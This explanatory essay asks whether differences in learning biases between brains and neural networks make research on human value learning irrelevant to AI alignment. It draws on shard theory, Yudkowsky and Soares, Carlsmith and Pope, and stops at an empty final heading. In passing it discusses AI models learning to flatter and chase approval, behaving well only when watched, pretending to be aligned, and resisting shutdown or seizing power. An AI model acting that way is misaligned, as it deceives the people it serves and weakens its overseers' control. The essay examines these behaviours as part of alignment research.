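# Do different learning biases make research on human value learning irrelevant to AI?

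## What inductive biases are and how the objection arose

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to act on people's values and intentions. One of its subjects is value learning, the process by which a system comes to know and care about what humans consider good and bad. Humans learn values too. Children grow up among parents, teachers and other children, and by adulthood they usually hold values that their community recognizes. Some alignment researchers therefore study how people acquire and teach values, and use the results to guide AI training. This work can be called human-based value learning research. One example is shard theory, an account of human values by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), introduced the theory as a perspective on alignment that looks for what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

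An obvious objection to applying research on human value learning to AI is that AI systems have different architectures and learning biases from brains, so research on children may be irrelevant to AI. One reply is that human genes leave much room for variation in ethics, so human learning would still be a useful reference point. Both arguments depend on the machine learning concept of inductive bias.

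### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is what makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit its data equally well. The definition goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whom Gordon and Desjardins quote as calling a bias "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The term does not imply a flaw. A glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum gives the example of someone who has seen the sun rise every day and expects it to rise tomorrow. Logic alone does not justify that expectation, since the laws of physics could fail overnight. It comes from a bias, and without some bias the observer could not conclude anything.

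Number puzzles show the same thing on a small scale. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, takes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10. But a polynomial of degree four, which has five adjustable coefficients, can pass through all four given points and then continue with 42 or any other number. The data fit all these continuations equally well, so favoring 10 takes a preference for straight lines. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use an example in which a learner hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess which other strings are. One learner thinks of the number line and offers "3,4 -> 5". Another offers "3,4 -> 3", thinking that valid strings share characters with the example.

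The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a learner without inductive biases cannot generalize well. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) describes the theorem as showing that any learning algorithm will generalize better on some kinds of data and worse on others. Children and neural networks must therefore both have inductive biases, so the objection can only be about how much their biases differ.

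Probability theory offers a way to write a bias down. In a Bayesian model, one that represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, the bias typically takes the form of a prior, as *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) explains. The prior is the set of probabilities that the learner gives to the candidate generalizations before it sees any data. For two candidates the revision rule is short:

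posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how strongly the learner favors one candidate over its rival at the start. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new observation if that candidate is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. When both candidates predict the observation equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

The odds can represent a learner's preferences even if the learner, whether a child or a network, never carries out the multiplication. Griffiths and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can describe the ideal solution to a learning problem without describing the steps by which a mind or machine approximates it.

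### What carries the bias in a brain and in a network

In a brain, the deepest source of inductive bias is the genome. Zador argues that most animal behavior comes from wiring present at birth, and much less from clever learning. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. But the genome cannot list every connection. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) ask how a comparatively simple genome can specify a circuit with trillions of connections. Zador's answer is that genes encode rules for wiring, and learning fills in the rest. A young rat forms a map of space the first time it explores outside the nest, so the capacity to form maps is innate, but the content of each map depends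 on where the rat has been.

Genes also affect what a young animal attends to, and so what data it learns from. Monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see them. Human babies seem to have biases toward tracking objects and inferring causes, according to Griffiths and colleagues. Burrows, maps and faces are quite different from morality, so these findings leave open how much of human ethics depends on comparable innate structure.

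Several components shape what an artificial network learns, as genes, wiring and attention do in a brain. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) groups these components under architecture, training algorithm and the handling of training data.

Architecture is how the network's units connect. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which biases it toward treating a shape the same way wherever it appears. Initialization sets the starting values of the weights, which are the adjustable strengths of the connections. The optimizer changes the weights during training, and it also favors some solutions over others that fit equally well. Penalties on large weights and the order of training examples add less obvious biases.

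Developers do not knowingly choose all of a system's inductive biases. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) observes that researchers often notice a bias only when an approach works well on one kind of data and badly on another, and that not all biases are well understood.

Earlier training also shapes a network's inductive biases, because what the network has already learned affects how it learns next. Griffiths and colleagues describe meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small learning tasks before it is given a new one. If those tasks involve sorting objects by shape, the network develops a bias toward shape, but the same architecture can develop a bias toward color if the tasks involve sorting by color instead. In one version of the method, this training produces initial weights that act like a Bayesian prior when the network learns something new.

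The same paper makes the larger claim that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks that start from scratch. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human text. Anyone who compares a network's biases with a child's therefore has to specify the network's stage of training. A difference in architecture is not enough to predict how a pretrained model will generalize from a moral lesson.

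### Two learners and a toy

A small invented case shows what a difference in bias can and cannot do. Two learners attend the same nursery school, and the teachers correct both of them for taking classmates' toys. Two rules would explain the corrections:

- Rule A: do not take others' things.
- Rule B: do not take others' things while an adult watches.

Every correction so far followed a theft that an adult saw. Both rules predict those corrections equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each time, and even a hundred corrections don't change the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the child starts with odds of 9:1 in favor of rule A, and the other learner, which could be a neural network, starts with 1:9. After the same corrections, the child is still 90% confident of rule A and the other learner is still 90% confident of rule B.

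Then a child takes a toy while no adult is in the room, and a teacher who finds out an hour later makes the child give it back. A teacher who means rule A would probably do this, but a teacher who means rule B would have little reason to, since no adult was watching. If the chance is 90% under rule A and 10% under rule B, the observation is nine times as likely under A, and each learner multiplies its odds of A over B by nine.

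| Evidence so far | Child, odds of A to B | Other learner, odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9:1 | 1:9 |
| Any number of corrections for witnessed thefts | 9:1 | 1:9 |
| One correction for an unwitnessed theft | 81:1 | 1:1 |
| Two corrections for unwitnessed thefts | 729:1 | 9:1 |

After two such observations, the other learner is where the child began. It will always be two observations behind, because each observation multiplies both learners' odds by the same factor, but the lag soon stops mattering in practice. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) mentions the general pattern that the likelihood comes to dominate the prior as observations accumulate. A learner's bias therefore determines its conclusion only when the data don't settle the question.

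That is less comforting than it sounds, because the data in moral education often don't settle which rule a learner has picked up. Adults mostly correct the behavior they see, so observations that distinguish rule A from rule B are rare. A learner with an unusual prior could go through years of ordinary correction and show no sign of it until left unsupervised.

Some biases also can't be corrected with more data. *The Technology of Outrage* gives the example of a model that can only draw straight lines. If the true relationship is a line, two points may be enough to find it. If it is a curve such as y = x², the model will stay wrong however much data it receives. A learner that cannot represent a rule gives it a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that. Enough data will therefore remove a difference in bias between learners that start with different preferences among the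 same possibilities, but not when one of them lacks the right possibility altogether.

The arithmetic also covers only the half of value learning in which a learner works out which rule the teachers mean. It doesn't cover whether the learner cares about that rule. A learner that puts the odds at 729:1 in favor of rule A could still empty the toy box whenever the adults went out.

### "Natural Value Learning"

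Proposals for machines that learn human values predate this objection. GreaterWrong's encyclopedia entry *Value Learning* credits the idea to Daniel Dewey in 2011. Dewey worried that an agent trained to collect rewards would maximize them even where they differed from what people value. He suggested giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, or rules for scoring outcomes, each with a probability. The agent would evaluate its actions against all of them in light of its experience. The designers of such a scheme supply the prior over values themselves.

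The same index lists "Natural Value Learning", a short forum post by Chris van Merwijk dated 20 March 2022. Van Merwijk called a value learning process natural to the extent that humans play basically the same role in it as when they socialize children, or adults who never learned the norms. In a natural process, the machine's way of learning suits the people who teach it. They have to adapt to an unnatural one, and would make important mistakes if they relied on ordinary habits of raising children.

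He offered three scenarios that were deliberately a little comic, and he did not present any of them as realistic. In the least natural one, a superintelligent system scans the internet, models the distribution of human minds, predicts what humanity would want if it were wiser, and carries that out. In a somewhat more natural one, a laboratory trains agents in simulation and hires many thousands of people to score the agents' behavior, including in odd situations that other AI systems generated as tests. In the most natural one, household robots know little about norms at first, so they are cautious. They learn from their owners' everyday annoyance, for instance, not to clear away a plate while somebody is still eating from it.

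Van Merwijk tentatively thought that more natural proposals are somewhat more reliable, and that people should be warier of less natural ones. He reasoned that human values are fragile and that nobody understands well how brains represent or learn them, so a feedback method far from the way people normally express their values risks losing information.

Van Merwijk raised the objection himself, in the comments on his post. A commenter had questioned whether children learn their values from parents at all, since genes may fix important parts of them and peers may teach most of the rest. Van Merwijk thought this largely beside the point, because values pass from older people to younger ones whether or not the older people are parents. He then wrote that perhaps the main reason to think his post irrelevant was that the inductive biases of AI systems would be "too different" from those of humans.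 He replied to this objection in brackets, saying that genes still allow a lot of variability in ethics.

He did not develop either remark. The bracketed one has at least two readings, one about genetic differences between people and one about how much room genes leave for culture, and they support different conclusions. The commenter answered that differences in reward functions, the signals that determine which outcomes get reinforced, matter more than differences in inductive biases.

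Another commenter argued that no human alive deserves to be trusted with the powers that AI may bring, so the methods that train humans cannot be good enough. This objection is about the quality of the human result, so it would apply even if children and networks learned in exactly the same way. It is separate from van Merwijk's doubt about whether the human process is informative about AI.

### How strong a claim the objection makes

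The objection that human and AI learning biases are "too different" can support conclusions that vary widely in strength. The weakest is that findings about human learners don't prove anything about AI. This is true, but it hardly undermines human-based research, because a result from one neural network doesn't prove anything about the next one either. A stronger conclusion is that such findings are weak evidence, so researchers should let them shift their opinions only slightly and prefer direct evidence from AI systems where it exists. The strongest, and the only one that would make the research irrelevant, is that they are no evidence at all.

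The likelihood ratio makes these distinctions precise. Suppose psychologists find that children learn to hide their misconduct when adults correct only what they see. A researcher wants to know whether an AI model trained under similar supervision will learn to misbehave unobserved. If the finding is 1.2 times as likely when that hypothesis about AI is true as when it is false, it is weak evidence, and it moves the researcher from even odds to 6:5, or a probability of about 55%. A ratio of exactly 1 should not change anyone's estimate, and no finite ratio would prove the hypothesis.

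Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would bring even odds to about 6:1. But findings about humans are not fully independent as evidence about AI, since a single mismatch between brains and networks could undermine many of them at once. A skeptic can therefore grant that each study provides a little evidence and still deny that many of them together provide strong evidence.

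For the ratio to be exactly 1, children and AI systems must differ in bias, and the finding must depend on nothing they share. The nursery school shows why this is hard to satisfy. If a psychologist found that most children there settle on rule A, she would have learned mainly about the children's prior, and a network with a different prior could well settle on rule B. But she might instead find that the teachers' corrections never distinguish rule A from rule B, which is a gap in the lessons that affects every learner who receives them.

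## The case that findings about humans do not carry over

The objection is strongest when it concerns something that every child has and an AI system lacks. If the effects of an upbringing depend on it, even conclusive findings about children would be little help in predicting what the same upbringing would do to an AI system.

The proposal critics have in mind comes from Gopnik's *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, which suggests that people who want an autonomous robot to share human goals should look to caregivers (the parents, grandparents, baby-sitters and preschool teachers who raise children).

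### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized this kind of proposal in 2008 in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. The title comes from a science fiction plot he had heard described. The heroes capture an alien ship that can dematerialize and fly through asteroids. Their captain pries off the control lever and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too. A real lever would do nothing there, because the machinery it controlled would still be on the alien ship.

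Yudkowsky argues that kind parenting makes a child kind only because the child has inborn machinery that responds to kindness in that way. He supports this with an example from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat when it gets cold needs more genetic complexity than one that always has a thick coat, because it also needs a way to sense cold and a connection from that sensor to its fur. Someone who sees only the cold and the thicker fur that follows may attribute the fur entirely to the cold.

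Culture works the same way in his account. A fish could not be raised as a Mormon, because it lacks the machinery a child uses to absorb a religion. That machinery also does more than copy what surrounds it. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a creole, a true language with syntax that the mixture lacked.

Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that only maximizes the number of paperclips would still do so after a childhood with loving parents. Developers who wanted it to answer love with kindness would have to design that response into it. He thinks this would be harder than making the AI kind regardless of its upbringing, and nobody knows how to do even that.

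The essay also explains why people overlook the machinery. Parenting varies from family to family, so its effects are easy to notice, while the machinery stays much the same in everyone. A made-up formula shows what this does to research:

kindness = baseline + effect × machinery × kind treatment

Here machinery is 1 in a learner with the inborn response and 0 in a learner without it. Nearly every child in a psychologist's sample has a value close to 1, so she finds that kind treatment works and has no reason to consider machinery. Her result is correct for children, but kind treatment has no effect on a learner with a value of 0, and a larger sample of children would never show her that.

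Part of the essay's argument doesn't fit language models. Yudkowsky pictured programmers who would have to write an AI's emotional responses line by line, and he asked whether anyone would really write the code for a sullen teenager. Developers of language models don't write such responses. A model picks up patterns from its training text, which contains many descriptions of people who return kindness for kindness. It may therefore have learned to respond this way even though no programmer decided that it should. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds. Anyone who proposes to raise an AI like a child has to explain what in the AI would respond to the upbringing, and why it would respond as a child does.

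Yudkowsky and Nate Soares updated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, they argue that neither babies nor AIs start as blank slates. They write that the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man" failed because human psychology is less malleable than the Soviets believed. An AI, they say, would respond differently from a person to the Soviet program, or to a kindergarten, because its architecture and origin are so different. The Soviet case supports only the claim about humans, and only weakly, since many other things went wrong in the Soviet Union.

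In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that a model that learns from human writing can imitate human traits, but they deny that it thereby has them, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't get drunk. The comparison is less convincing for kindness than for drunkenness, which is a state of the body. If an AI reliably acted for other people's good, including in unfamiliar situations and when nobody was checking, it would have most of what people want from a kind AI. The danger is that the imitation might hold only in situations like those in the training text.

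Empathy is an obvious candidate for the inborn machinery. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template. This would explain why people wince when they see a rock land on somebody else's toe. AI builders might hope to get the same effect by copying the brain's general design. *Against empathy-by-default* disputes this, arguing that brains can easily attach quite different feelings to two situations that have something in common. A brain could find its own happiness motivating and remain indifferent to someone else's.

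### Outside the human range

Some critics of shard theory make a related argument that doesn't depend on AI lacking any of the machinery humans learn with. Even among people, values vary with genes and surroundings, and an AI's equivalents of both probably lie far outside the human range. Its "genes" would be things like its architecture, optimizer and initial weights. Its "surroundings" are a huge body of text followed by large numbers of graded tasks, without hunger, siblings or years of dependence on the same few adults.

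Studies of human upbringing could be reliable within the range of human learning biases but misleading when extrapolated to AI systems outside it. Similarly, a person who studied water only between 10 and 90 degrees Celsius would find smooth, dependable trends but wouldn't learn from them that water freezes and boils.

This argument supports a weaker conclusion than the detached lever does. Kind treatment has no effect on an AI that lacks the machinery altogether, but its effect on an AI outside the observed range is unknown, so human findings are weaker evidence but still count. An AI may also fall within that range in some respects. Developers could correct a model about as often, and with about as many gaps, as parents correct a child. A finding that depends mainly on the pattern of correction might then apply to the model, while one that depends on a baby's attachment to its mother probably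 would not.

### Two chimpanzees in human homes

The closest thing to a real test comes from psychologists who raised young chimpanzees in their homes. This method, called cross-fostering, resembles the experiments in which deer mice raised pups of another species.

In 1931, Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a female chimpanzee about seven and a half months old, and raised her for nine months with their son Donald, who was about ten months old at the start. They dressed her, fed her at the table and cuddled her as they did Donald, and they gave both infants the same tests. In *The Ape and the Child* (1933), they reported that Gua learned to eat with a spoon and drink from a glass. At first she responded to more spoken phrases than Donald, but he had overtaken her by the end, and she never said a word. Donald also began to copy her food calls.

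Keith and Catherine Hayes tried for much longer. They adopted Viki soon after her birth in 1947 and raised her until she died at six. They worked hard on her speech, even moving her lips into position with their fingers. She learned to say a hoarse "mama", "papa" and "cup", and perhaps one more word. She was much better at copying actions, including household chores such as dusting. Catherine Hayes described the early years in *The Ape in Our House* (1951).

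Both experiments support the point about machinery. Donald and Gua shared a house, parents and a daily routine, but only Donald went on to talk. The chimpanzees did learn a good deal from their upbringing, including table manners, responses to speech and, in Viki's case, domestic habits. Inborn differences mattered more for some abilities than for others, so knowing only that a learner is different isn't enough to predict how an upbringing will affect it.

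Chimpanzees are a poor stand-in for a capable AI. Their most striking failure was in speech, which is partly why the comparison is weak, since language is what current AI models do best and the chimpanzees' failure may have come partly from poor control of the voice. Chimpanzees also have strong drives of their own that may work against human lessons, and a network has no reason to share them. Each family raised one animal, and Gua went back to a primate colony while still an infant. Most importantly, the experimenters measured skills and habits much more than values. Gua's obedience doesn't show whether she cared about what the Kelloggs wanted.

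In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Viteri imagines an AI whose training matches a human childhood in "all the relevant ways", perhaps with a loving family and peers it must learn to get along with. He expects most alignment researchers to predict an alien mind, but he thinks that once an AI is capable enough, training data and procedure matter more than transistors, gradient descent and network design. The apes cannot serve as a test of this claim because chimpanzees are not capable enough. His scenario also assumes a good deal, because the detached lever argument implies that a childhood includes the child's responses, which an AI may lack.

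### When a simpler rule wins

A network also has learning biases of its own, which may lead it away from the values its developers tried to teach. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations. Most alignment methods work by shaping the data, for example with model answers or human ratings. Human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a rule of thumb that satisfies most of the training examples can be far simpler, and the network may learn that instead.

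Yudkowsky and Soares give a plausible case in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. The data used to train an AI assistant don't clearly separate helping people from getting them to say that the assistant is helpful. This is the same problem as the two rules in the nursery school, with raters in place of teachers. Yudkowsky and Soares take flattery by current models as a sign that these models have learned to chase approval, but they also note that training often rewarded flattery directly. Insofar as it did, the models learned to do what was rewarded, and a child given the same feedback might have learned that too.

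To explain how a preference for simplicity can win, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical framework by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. They compare two regions in the space of possible network weights. The networks in one region use a simple shortcut, and those in the other follow the intended solution, which is more complex but fits the data better. After some smaller terms drop out, the result for a Bayesian learner is

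log odds of shortcut over intended solution ≈ C × log n − L × n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average extra error per example that the shortcut causes, and C is the difference in complexity between the two solutions, measured by the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is low for a solution in a broad basin, where small changes to the weights barely increase the error.

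The penalty for errors grows in proportion to n, while the reward for simplicity grows only with the logarithm of n. The intended solution therefore wins with enough data, but that can be a lot of data. The table uses C = 10 for illustration.

| Extra error per example from the shortcut (L) | Examples needed before the intended solution overtakes it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 9,100 |
| 0.001 | about 117,000 |
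| 0.0001 | about 1.4 million |

L is small when the shortcut fails only in rare cases, and in moral education the cases that distinguish it from the intended solution are often rare. If both solutions fit equally well, L is zero, and more data of the same kind increase the shortcut's lead. The lead grows because each solution is a region of weight settings, and as examples accumulate, the number of settings that still fit shrinks faster around the intended solution, which is more complex. In the nursery school, however, each rule was a single fixed hypothesis, so uninformative corrections did not change the odds.

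The theory is a limited guide to real training because it describes Bayesian inference with large amounts of data, while developers train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) as evidence that gradient descent can follow a similar course. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned a regression task. They first moved toward a simpler solution that generalized, then settled on a more complex one that memorized the training data. The experiment supports the mechanism but not the further idea that simplicity works against good values, since simplicity here favored the solution most people would want.

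People and neural networks both favor simple rules, but different rules are simple for each. A child who already feels distress at another child's crying may need few lessons to learn not to hit. A network without that response would have to learn the rule some other way. A pretrained language model may have learned a usable concept of honesty from text before anyone tries to make it honest. Research on children therefore can't show which moral rules are easy for a particular network to learn.

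### How many minds fit the data

Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on any particular bias. On another page of the supplement, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colors, without caring about red barns at all. Most likely it would have a mixture of such preferences. Any of these mixtures would lead it to paint the barn, but what it would do if it became much smarter depends on which mixture it has, and they think nobody can tell.

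In its simplest form, this is a counting argument. Very many minds fit the training data and only a few of them have the intended values, so developers should expect to get one of the others. Findings about children would hardly matter, since human minds would be a tiny cluster among all the possibilities.

Critics reply that the number of possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. Infinitely many formulas fit 2, 4, 6, 8, yet it is easy to guess how the next person will continue the sequence. Deep networks also seem to favor simple functions, because many different settings of the weights compute the same simple function, which gives training many ways to reach it. In an essay responding to the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that a worry about too many functions fitting limited data would apply to machine learning in general, and that it fails to account for how well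 trained systems often do on inputs unlike those in their training.

Training may be less chaotic than the barn example suggests. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that a continuous path of low error can connect the results of separate training runs. This evidence is suggestive at most, because two networks with equally low error can still behave differently in new situations.

The reply defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that the likely outcomes resemble human values. The simplest function that fits the data could be a shortcut, which is what Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear. The reply may even weaken the case for relying on research on children. If the outcome depends in a regular way on the network's design and data, the obvious way to predict it is to study networks.

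In *If AIs are trained on human data*, also part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human data make human values a more likely outcome, but not by enough. They compare this to monkeys at typewriters, which are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but still won't produce it. The comparison assumes that human values are an astronomically small target to begin with, and they give no estimate of how small the target is for an AI.

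Carlsmith gives a reason to expect a bigger benefit. Natural selection could not have made early humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so it already has these concepts when its motives take shape. He accepts that an AI could understand a concept without being motivated by it. Still, he finds the idea of an extremely alien mind hard to reconcile with how easily fairly basic methods have produced humanlike, reasonably well-behaved assistants.

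### Safety without human-like motives

Carlsmith nonetheless thinks it plausible that the motives of current and future AIs will turn out to be strange, but he denies that this would make disaster inevitable. If he is right, safe AI may not need human-like motives at all, which would be another reason to think research on children is irrelevant.

Carlsmith's argument depends on what people ask an AI to do. He is willing to grant that if they built one to pursue its own long-term goals as hard as it could, even slightly wrong values might leave a world with almost nothing that humans care about. But he thinks people should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses "rogue" options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. That AI's task is closer to sorting actions into acceptable and unacceptable than to perfecting the world.

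Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures altered to fool them. They can still recognize cats reliably enough to be useful, including in photographs unlike those they were trained on. Such differences from human judgment would matter much more if a system had to produce the most cat-like image possible, because any oddity in its concept of a cat would affect the result.

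Carlsmith makes the same point by comparing an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain other cases. The second AI is not necessarily dangerous, because schmonesty may also match honesty in the new situations that matter. Similarly, two honest people can agree about nearly everything in daily life even if they disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases.

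If this is right, developers could study directly in AI models whether a system refuses dangerous actions, and they would not need an account of how children come to care about others. But the approach would have problems even if the AI's concepts were perfectly human. An AI averse to lying might find a harmful plan that involves no lies, or it might lie anyway when enough was at stake. Making the aversion absolute could leave the AI too cautious to be useful.

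Carlsmith grants that it is harder to predict how alien motives will apply in a new case, and that such motives make it harder to tell whether an AI is only pretending to be well behaved. An odd mistake about a cat photograph is tolerable, but he wants far higher reliability from systems that could do catastrophic damage. He describes relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives as extremely dangerous.

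His concession gives developers a reason to prefer human-like motives even if they only want an AI that follows instructions. People have long experience of how honest people behave under pressure or temptation, but no experience of how a schmonest machine would behave. That experience is useful only if the AI's honesty generalizes the way a person's does, and developers would have to test that on the AI itself.

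## The case that human learning is the best evidence available

People come to care about things in the world, such as their children, their dogs and sometimes their jewelry. Turner and Pope start from this observation, which the critics don't dispute. Some process in human brains must produce this caring, so researchers who look for that process know it exists. They have no such assurance that a design for AI motivation would work if it exists only on paper.

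Turner made the argument in a 2022 essay. He credited Pope's habit of asking how people deal with whatever part of the alignment problem looked hard.

### A process that must exist

Turner's example is the diamond maximizer, an old puzzle in alignment theory. The task is to describe a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This can be hard even though diamond has an exact definition, carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the program later replaces its theory of atoms with a better one, the definition may no longer refer to anything.

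Theorists approached the puzzle through AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with practically unlimited computing power. Turner found their ideas clever but saw no evidence favoring those ideas in particular. He compared the theorists to someone who hears that a friend has lost a phone and suggests checking one exact latitude and longitude. But some people already care about diamonds, and their genes and surroundings were enough to make them care.

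One reader objected that people want diamonds only because marketing made them a symbol of wealth, not for their chemistry. Turner replied that he had just introspected and felt weakly attracted to acquiring some. His answer is fair, but it also shows how little the existence proof establishes. Someone who likes diamonds may want a ring but would be horrified to see the Earth turned into diamonds. The existence of people proves that a mind can care about real objects, among many other things, but not that a developer can pick an object and reliably make a mind care about it.

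Turner explains why he values this evidence so highly by imagining an alien visitor who says its people solved alignment a while ago. They built computers out of protein and trained them, as far as the alien remembers, with something like deep reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a network did to earn a reward. The rewards were crude, and one fired when the sensors detected a certain carbohydrate. Some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien can't promise that the method works at higher levels of intelligence or with other architectures, but it leaves a few billion of the computers behind for study.

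Turner thinks that after such a visit, many alignment researchers should make it their top priority to find out how the aliens did it. The protein computers in the story represent people. He acknowledges that the aliens apparently aimed for human values while evolution had no aim, but he considers this irrelevant because the machines exist either way. The difference does make the story more encouraging than the facts, because anyone who produced human values on purpose would have a method for doing so, and evolution doesn't show that such a method exists.

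The alien's warning about other architectures is the objection from different learning biases. Turner grants that humans may have special inductive biases and would grow totally different values without them, but he asks, "if that were true, wouldn't that be important to know?"

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the difference in biases is a reason not to study human learning. If children become kind only because of an inborn response, as Yudkowsky argues, developers need to know what that response is, and they could learn that from research on people. But they would then be using the research to list things a network might lack, because they could no longer assume that an upbringing that works on children would work on a network.

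Even that list could be hard to draw up from human studies alone, because everyone in a psychologist's sample may share the trait that matters. She would need to find people who lack it, which is sometimes possible, or compare humans with a different kind of learner, such as a neural network.

Turner wants to understand how learning produces values well enough to steer the process, so that he could build an AI that makes diamonds and then adjust the training to get one that presses green buttons. He doesn't want to argue that because alignment works well enough for people and dogs, it will work for a slightly superhuman AI. He grants that human values might be too messy to understand this well, in which case simpler artificial agents would be better to study. But he finds the evidence for such messiness surprisingly weak, and he recommends returning to the human case after every major discovery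 in machine learning.

Defenders of this approach compare it to the study of flight. The aerodynamic principles behind bird flight also apply to aircraft that can lift far more than any bird, and the Wright brothers could build a plane without repeating the evolution of birds. Similarly, the fact that an AI won't go through human evolution doesn't by itself show that it can't acquire empathy.

Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, so he and his brother built gliders with wings that twisted. But they chose the shape of their wings by testing up to 200 small models in a wind tunnel. The comparison therefore supports testing ideas on machines at least as strongly as it supports studying people to find those ideas.

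Another skeptic compared Turner's claim to saying that nuclear forces hold a wealth of untapped energy, which is true but doesn't help until somebody finds a way to use it. A defender answered that people have worked hard to harness nuclear forces, while alignment researchers have made little effort to learn from how humans form values. This reply was a reasonable case for trying in 2022, though it gave no reason to expect success.

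### Why Pope prefers human learning to evolution

Pope's argument, also from 2022, is about which comparison should guide what we expect of AI. Yudkowsky had warned that training an AI hard on one objective might leave it with a different goal, and he used evolution as his example. Natural selection favored whatever spread an organism's genes, yet people don't make that their goal, and many use contraception.

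Pope replied that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. It changed genes, which set up a brain that learns, and the brain acquired its values from experience. A researcher who knows how a person's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what the person has experienced would gain no further information about that person's values from studying evolution. AI training resembles this learning within a lifetime because gradient descent changes the network directly, much as experience changes the brain.

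Pope also thinks the number of adjustable parts in a system strongly affects how it learns, and AI training is closer to a human lifetime in this respect too. The table gives rough figures for his comparison and adds a column for AI.

| | Human evolution | A human lifetime | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Weights of a network |
| Approximate number | 3 billion base pairs | 100 trillion or more | Billions to trillions in large models |
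| Cases available | One species | Billions of people | Many models |
| Room for experiments | Almost none | Some, within ethical limits | A great deal |

Pope also argues that human learning provides many more cases to study than human evolution does. People differ somewhat in their brains, rewards and surroundings, so each person is a separate observation of how values form. Together, they cover more of the range of possible learning processes than the single evolution of the human species. Researchers can also observe human learning as it happens and sometimes intervene in it, while they mostly have to guess at the selection pressures on early humans.

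Pope's last argument is that evolution could not have made humans value genetic fitness. It includes Carlsmith's point that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Pope adds that selection can only favor traits that vary, and no early human valued fitness even slightly more than the others did. Turner makes a similar point about reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it and so can't strengthen a thought nobody has. Pope says the things people do come to value are usually easy to form a concept of.

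A reader asked how this would work for people who care about doing what is right, since even professional philosophers disagree about what that is. An AI could form several competing concepts of rightness and come to value the wrong one. Pope's argument explains why evolution's failure was special, but doesn't settle which concept an AI would come to value.

Pope then put numbers on his sources of evidence about how training objectives relate to the values a system ends up with:

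- about 60% from human learning
- about 4% from human evolution
- about 36% from everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and current results in machine learning

He called the estimate "not very deeply considered". In a later note, he said he had learned more about inductive biases and deep learning theory. He said his weights had shifted "quite a lot" toward current machine learning results, but he gave no new figures.

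The revision fits his own reasons, which mostly show that human learning is better evidence than evolution. By the same standards, AI models are better evidence than people, because their training is the process researchers want to predict, and developers can repeat it with one thing changed. In 2022, people were the only general intelligences anyone could study. That advantage has shrunk as AI systems have become capable of a wide range of work.

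The billions of cases also count for less than they seem to, because all of them belong to one species. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observations a set of similar ones is worth:

effective cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people, and r measures how alike any two people are compared with two learners drawn from the whole range of possible designs. Eight billion people provide as much evidence as about ten independent cases if r is 0.1, and as two if r is 0.5. The value of r is unknown and would differ between questions. For questions only about people, the shared design doesn't make a large sample less useful.

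Pope accepts that humans occupy a tiny region in the space of possible minds, and that this greatly limits what anyone can conclude about AI from them. But he argues that the evolution of one species is an even narrower sample. Under the formula, human learning is still better evidence than evolution, since two or ten cases are more than one, but the margin is much smaller than billions to one. Pope also doesn't count the many other species whose brains natural selection has shaped. Including them wouldn't help Yudkowsky much, however, because other animals lacked the concept of genetic fitness too.

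### Copying the painter

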